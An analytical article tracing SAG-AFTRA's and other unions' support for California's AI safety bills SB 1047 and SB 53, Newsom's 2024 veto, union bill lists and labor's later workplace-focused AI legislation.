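SAG-AFTRA's response was gentler, and the Los Angeles Times quoted no criticism of Newsom himself from the union. A spokesperson told the newspaper on the day of the veto that AI's dangers "are already being experienced" while its promise was still to come, and that society urgently needed regulation to avoid "inevitable catastrophes" from unchecked technology. This language about catastrophe was stronger than anything The Verge quoted from the union's letter.

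Some of the artists may have been less forgiving. The claim that Newsom had "played" them with the replica bills comes from a single anonymous person, whom Lovely quoted five days before the veto. The same person said that others trusted the governor. The suspicious artists were right about what Newsom would do, but the veto is little evidence of why he had signed the replica bills, which had strong support in the legislature and gave the union something it had long sought. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog made a similar charge openly after the veto, complaining that Newsom had advertised the 17 AI bills he had signed while listening to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". Newsom did use those bills to defend himself, mentioning in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen in the previous 30 days.

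There is no sign that the union's support changed the outcome. It came too late to affect the legislature's votes or the wording of the bill, and Newsom's message mentions neither SAG-AFTRA nor any other supporter. The opponents' influence is easier to see in his reasoning, but it is unclear how they gained it. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources credit Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom fight the 2021 recall and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times lists Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to that campaign. Donations this large probably helped people get a hearing, but they don't prove that anyone bought a veto, and Newsom also had famous Hollywood backers who supported the bill.

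The breadth of support may also have made it harder for Newsom to simply refuse. On the day of the veto he announced that AI experts would help the state develop safeguards, and he promised to work with the legislature on the issue the following year. The Los Angeles Times suggested that he might have been anticipating criticism. A year later he signed SB 53, a successor bill by Wiener that requires AI companies to disclose how they deal with catastrophic risks, according to Project Liberty's newsletter. Wiener credited "Hollywood", women's groups and young activists with advancing the debate, but he had reason to be generous to his allies, and he did not single out the union.

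The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought people worried about catastrophic AI risk were making a mistake by allying with performers. He said Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about such risks and would back anything that hurt AI. Conover's skeptical video gives him some support. But the artists' letter cited the warnings of AI company employees, which is hard to explain as mere dislike of the technology. Astral Codex Ten also thought the artists' letter showed a more specific interest in catastrophic risk than the union's letter did.

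The union remained on good terms with the governor after the veto. In October 2025 SAG-AFTRA, by then led by President Sean Astin, thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, another law protecting performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse' With New Law*.

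## How unusual the endorsement was for a union

In his second article for The Verge, Lovely wrote that SB 1047 was the first AI bill "not directly related to its industry" that SAG-AFTRA had supported. That is roughly right but too broad. At least two other unions had registered their support for SB 1047 months before SAG-AFTRA did.

### The union's list of AI bills

SAG-AFTRA's *GAPP AI Bills Report* (2024) is an occasionally updated list of federal and state AI bills that the union was following or backing. The 20 August 2024 edition has 19 entries, and SB 1047 isn't one of them.

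Ten of the 19 entries concern control over a person's voice or likeness. They include AB 2602 and AB 1836, the two California replica bills, and the federal NO FAKES Act, which would make people liable for unauthorized digital replicas. Three deal with fake sexual images, three with labeling AI-made content, and two with what developers disclose about their training data. The last is a New York bill to deny film tax credits to productions that replace workers with AI.

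Most of this plainly concerns performers, but a few entries go further. AB 1831, a California bill, outlawed obscene child sexual abuse material made with AI, a subject with no particular connection to acting. The AI Labeling Act would create a federal working group to help platforms identify AI-generated content, whoever made it. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for publishing information about the data and algorithms behind foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. That bill would have regulated some of the same companies as SB 1047, though the union was probably interested in it because of the training data.

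Lovely's statement, read literally, is too broad if listing a bill counts as backing it, but the list doesn't separate bills the union sponsored from bills it was only watching. SAG-AFTRA wrote that AB 1831 "will help prevent the sexual exploitation of children", which sounds like support, but it described the foundation model bill only neutrally, in the style of an official title. It is safer to say that SB 1047 was the first bill on the list aimed at catastrophic AI risk. None of the 19 August entries concerns weapons, attacks on infrastructure or models acting on their own.

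The union's endorsement was a "first" partly because it had had few earlier chances to endorse similar bills. Lovely himself called SB 1047 the first bill of its kind in California and the country's most significant AI safety legislation to date.

An open letter the union had signed, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, appears at the end of the August edition under "additional efforts" and is closer to SB 1047 than any of the listed bills. It called for governments to make software developers prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and to hold them liable if their safeguards were too easy to get around. SB 1047 applied much the same principle to different harms by requiring developers to take precautions against what other people might do with their models. Many of the bill's opponents objected to this principle, which SAG-AFTRA had accepted for deepfakes before it endorsed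 the bill.

### What the dates show

SAG-AFTRA's 2 December 2024 edition of the list included SB 1047 and noted the governor's veto. In his article, Lovely counted 18 other bills alongside SB 1047 on the union's tracker on 24 September, so the union added it within five weeks of the 20 August edition.

The list shows when somebody updated it, which may have been well after the union took a position. The August edition also leaves out the COPIED Act, a federal bill on tracing the origin of AI-made content, although the bill had been before the Senate since 11 July. Even the December edition was incomplete, omitting AB 2013, the training-data bill, which SAG-AFTRA had publicly backed in September. SB 1047's absence in August is therefore weak evidence that the union had no view of it, and no evidence that the union opposed it. The firmest date for the endorsement is still 10 September, when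 the union posted on X.

In the December edition of the list, SAG-AFTRA described SB 1047 in one bland sentence, as a bill "intended to help manage the risks associated with powerful AI models" while supporting innovation and public access. Its earlier letter to Newsom was more specific. Someone who read only the list could have missed that the bill concerned catastrophic risks.

SAG-AFTRA was selective about which AI bills it supported. According to Lovely, California passed more than 40 AI bills in 2024, on subjects ranging from self-driving trucks to election misinformation. The union's December list has four California bills, a small share even allowing for omissions like AB 2013. This counts against a more cynical reading of the endorsement. Astral Codex Ten wrote that the union's letter sounded like the work of a group willing to support "basically any anti-AI legislation".

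### The other unions behind SB 1047

On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and its fellow sponsors named five labor organizations among the bill's supporters: SAG-AFTRA, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Iron Workers, and the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's umbrella body for unions.

The Iron Workers were the first union to back the bill. A Senate committee analysis from April 2024, reproduced by CalMatters, lists their California district council as the only union among 41 supporters. Most of the others were AI safety groups and start-ups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters in its analysis of 18 June, and the only union was SEIU's California council. SAG-AFTRA's public support came about five months after the Iron Workers' and nearly three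 months after SEIU's. When The Verge reported SAG-AFTRA's letter, it noted that the "nearly 2-million-strong SEIU" already backed the bill, but that figure is for the whole national union, not the California council on the official list.

The Iron Workers are missing from the June list, but they probably still supported the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and the start-up Imbue also dropped off the list between April and June. In September the sponsors still counted Imbue and the Iron Workers as supporters. The missing groups may not have written to the second committee.

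These unions' reasons for supporting the bill are much harder to establish. The two committees quoted arguments in favor from Wiener, the sponsors and a coalition of AI organizations, but none from a union. The sponsors' statement gives no date or reason for the support of UFCW and the Federation.

One possible motive is CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. The June version of the bill required the planners to consider how it would affect the state's ability to keep technology professionals in the public workforce, and SEIU represents many public employees. The final version added labor to the groups that would help plan the cluster, which suggests that somebody was looking after labor's interests in that part of the bill. The whistleblower protections would also have appealed to almost any union. But nothing on record connects either provision to a particular union's decision,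 and SEIU or the Iron Workers may just as well have been worried about the risks the bill described.

Other unions also supported the bill, and SAG-AFTRA endorsed it late. It stood out because it campaigned in public, while the other unions mostly appear as names on lists of supporters.

### Who came back for SB 53

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Unions' response to it is a test of whether they had taken a lasting interest in catastrophic AI risk or had just joined one popular campaign.

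The new law required much less of developers than SB 1047. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law sets no standard that the framework must meet and doesn't require audits. Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, while SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours in every case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost at least ten times as much.

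SB 53 also had weaker whistleblower protections than SB 1047, an area where unions had the most obvious stake. SB 1047 would have covered contractors, but late amendments removed them from SB 53, which protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

More labor organizations appear on the official list for SB 53 than on either of the two SB 1047 lists. In September 2025 the committee named the Federation, the Iron Workers and SEIU California as supporters, but not SAG-AFTRA or UFCW.

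| | SB 1047, Senate list, April 2024 | SB 1047, Assembly list, June 2024 | SB 1047, sponsors' list, September 2024 | SB 53, joint letter, August 2025 | SB 53, Assembly list, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SEIU | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UFCW | No | No | Yes | No | No |
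| SAG-AFTRA | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The joint letter in the table is the best evidence of what any of these other unions thought about catastrophic risk. The sponsor Encode Justice, by then also called Encode, published it on 7 August 2025 (Encode, 2025). The 34 signatories included representatives of the Iron Workers' district council and the Federation. They told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the benefits of "avoiding catastrophic harm" greatly outweighed the bill's cost. They cited a report by experts Newsom had convened, which listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among risks with "unclear but growing evidence". Two labor organizations thus signed an argument similar to the one SAG-AFTRA had made a year earlier. However, the sponsors signed first and most of the other signatories were AI safety groups, so the wording may not be what a union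 would have chosen.

Labor also had something concrete to gain. SB 53 reserves three of the 14 seats on the CalCompute planning group for labor organizations, and the group must recommend ways to prioritize the existing public-sector workforce. An endorsement can rest on both motives, and we can't tell from these lists how much each one mattered.

SAG-AFTRA's absence doesn't mean that it opposed SB 53 or had lost interest. The Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. In 2024, the union didn't endorse SB 1047 until the bill was on the governor's desk, so a committee list from before the final vote would not have included it then either. But other people were now promoting the bill. After the legislature passed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office published endorsements from eight researchers, entrepreneurs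 and heads of advocacy or philanthropic groups, none of them a union leader or actor.

The union also worked on issues that affected its members more directly. In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) announced that it was sponsoring AB 412, a bill by Bauer-Kahan to make AI developers disclose more about the copyrighted works they use for training. Two groups representing concept artists and voice actors co-sponsored the bill.

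### Washington and the states

In 2025 Congress considered overriding state and local AI laws and barring states from passing new ones for ten years. The Transportation Trades Department, a coalition of transport unions within the AFL-CIO (the main national federation of American unions), wrote to senators urging them to reject the idea. It warned of worker surveillance, firing by algorithm, deepfakes and "dangerous experimentation with AI-enabled automation systems". Its concerns were mostly about the workplace, but such a ban would also have stopped California from passing SB 53, so unions could help protect laws on catastrophic risk even if they opposed the ban for other reasons.

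In March 2026, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the Trump administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The union supported the framework's call for a federal law against the abuse of digital replicas and asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'* takes its headline from that passage but makes it sound like a blanket endorsement. The Motion Picture Association, which had opposed AB 1836, also welcomed the framework.

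President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which commissioned the framework, asked for a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. SAG-AFTRA could accept national rules in its own field. Its bills report notes that the NO FAKES Act would "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas, and a single standard suits performers who work across state lines. But a broad federal law could also override state laws on catastrophic risk, the kind of law the union had asked Newsom to sign in 2024. SAG-AFTRA's praise for the replica section suggests that replicas were its priority, though it doesn't show that the union wanted those other laws overridden.

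### What unions asked for in 2026

On 4 February 2026 labor leaders from across the country met in Sacramento to pressure Newsom, who was expected to run for president. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which organized the event, called AI "the biggest existential threat facing working Americans today", according to CalMatters' *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance* (2026). The threat was to people's livelihoods, as it had been when SAG-AFTRA used the phrase in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that the leaders wanted limits on AI in the workplace and protection against job losses from automation.

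The Federation's bills had the same focus. A news report posted on a California State Senate website describes a package with safeguards against spying on workers and restrictions on layoffs. Its best-known bill was SB 947, by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Piedmont Exedra's *'Be on the right side of history'* (2026) explains that the bill would have stopped businesses from basing management decisions about employees solely on an AI model's prediction. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) names the Federation as the bill's source and shows that the bill had cleared three Senate committees by mid-May. Wiener voted for it in one of them.

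Bills like this attract many more unions than SB 1047 or SB 53 did. In October 2025 a coalition wrote to Newsom in support of SB 7, an earlier bill on automated decisions at work. The signatories on the copy posted by EFF (2025), a digital rights group, include organizations of machinists, teachers, film and stage crews, nurses, firefighters, school employees, university staff and communications workers. None of those eight is on the lists described above of supporters for SB 1047 or SB 53.

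In September 2026, when nine AI bills were waiting for Newsom's decision, the Federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, summed up the aim of labor's own bills by telling CBS News that "no non-humans should be able to fire you or discipline you". The Federation had supported a law on catastrophic risk the year before, but the AI bills it wrote itself were about how employers manage workers.
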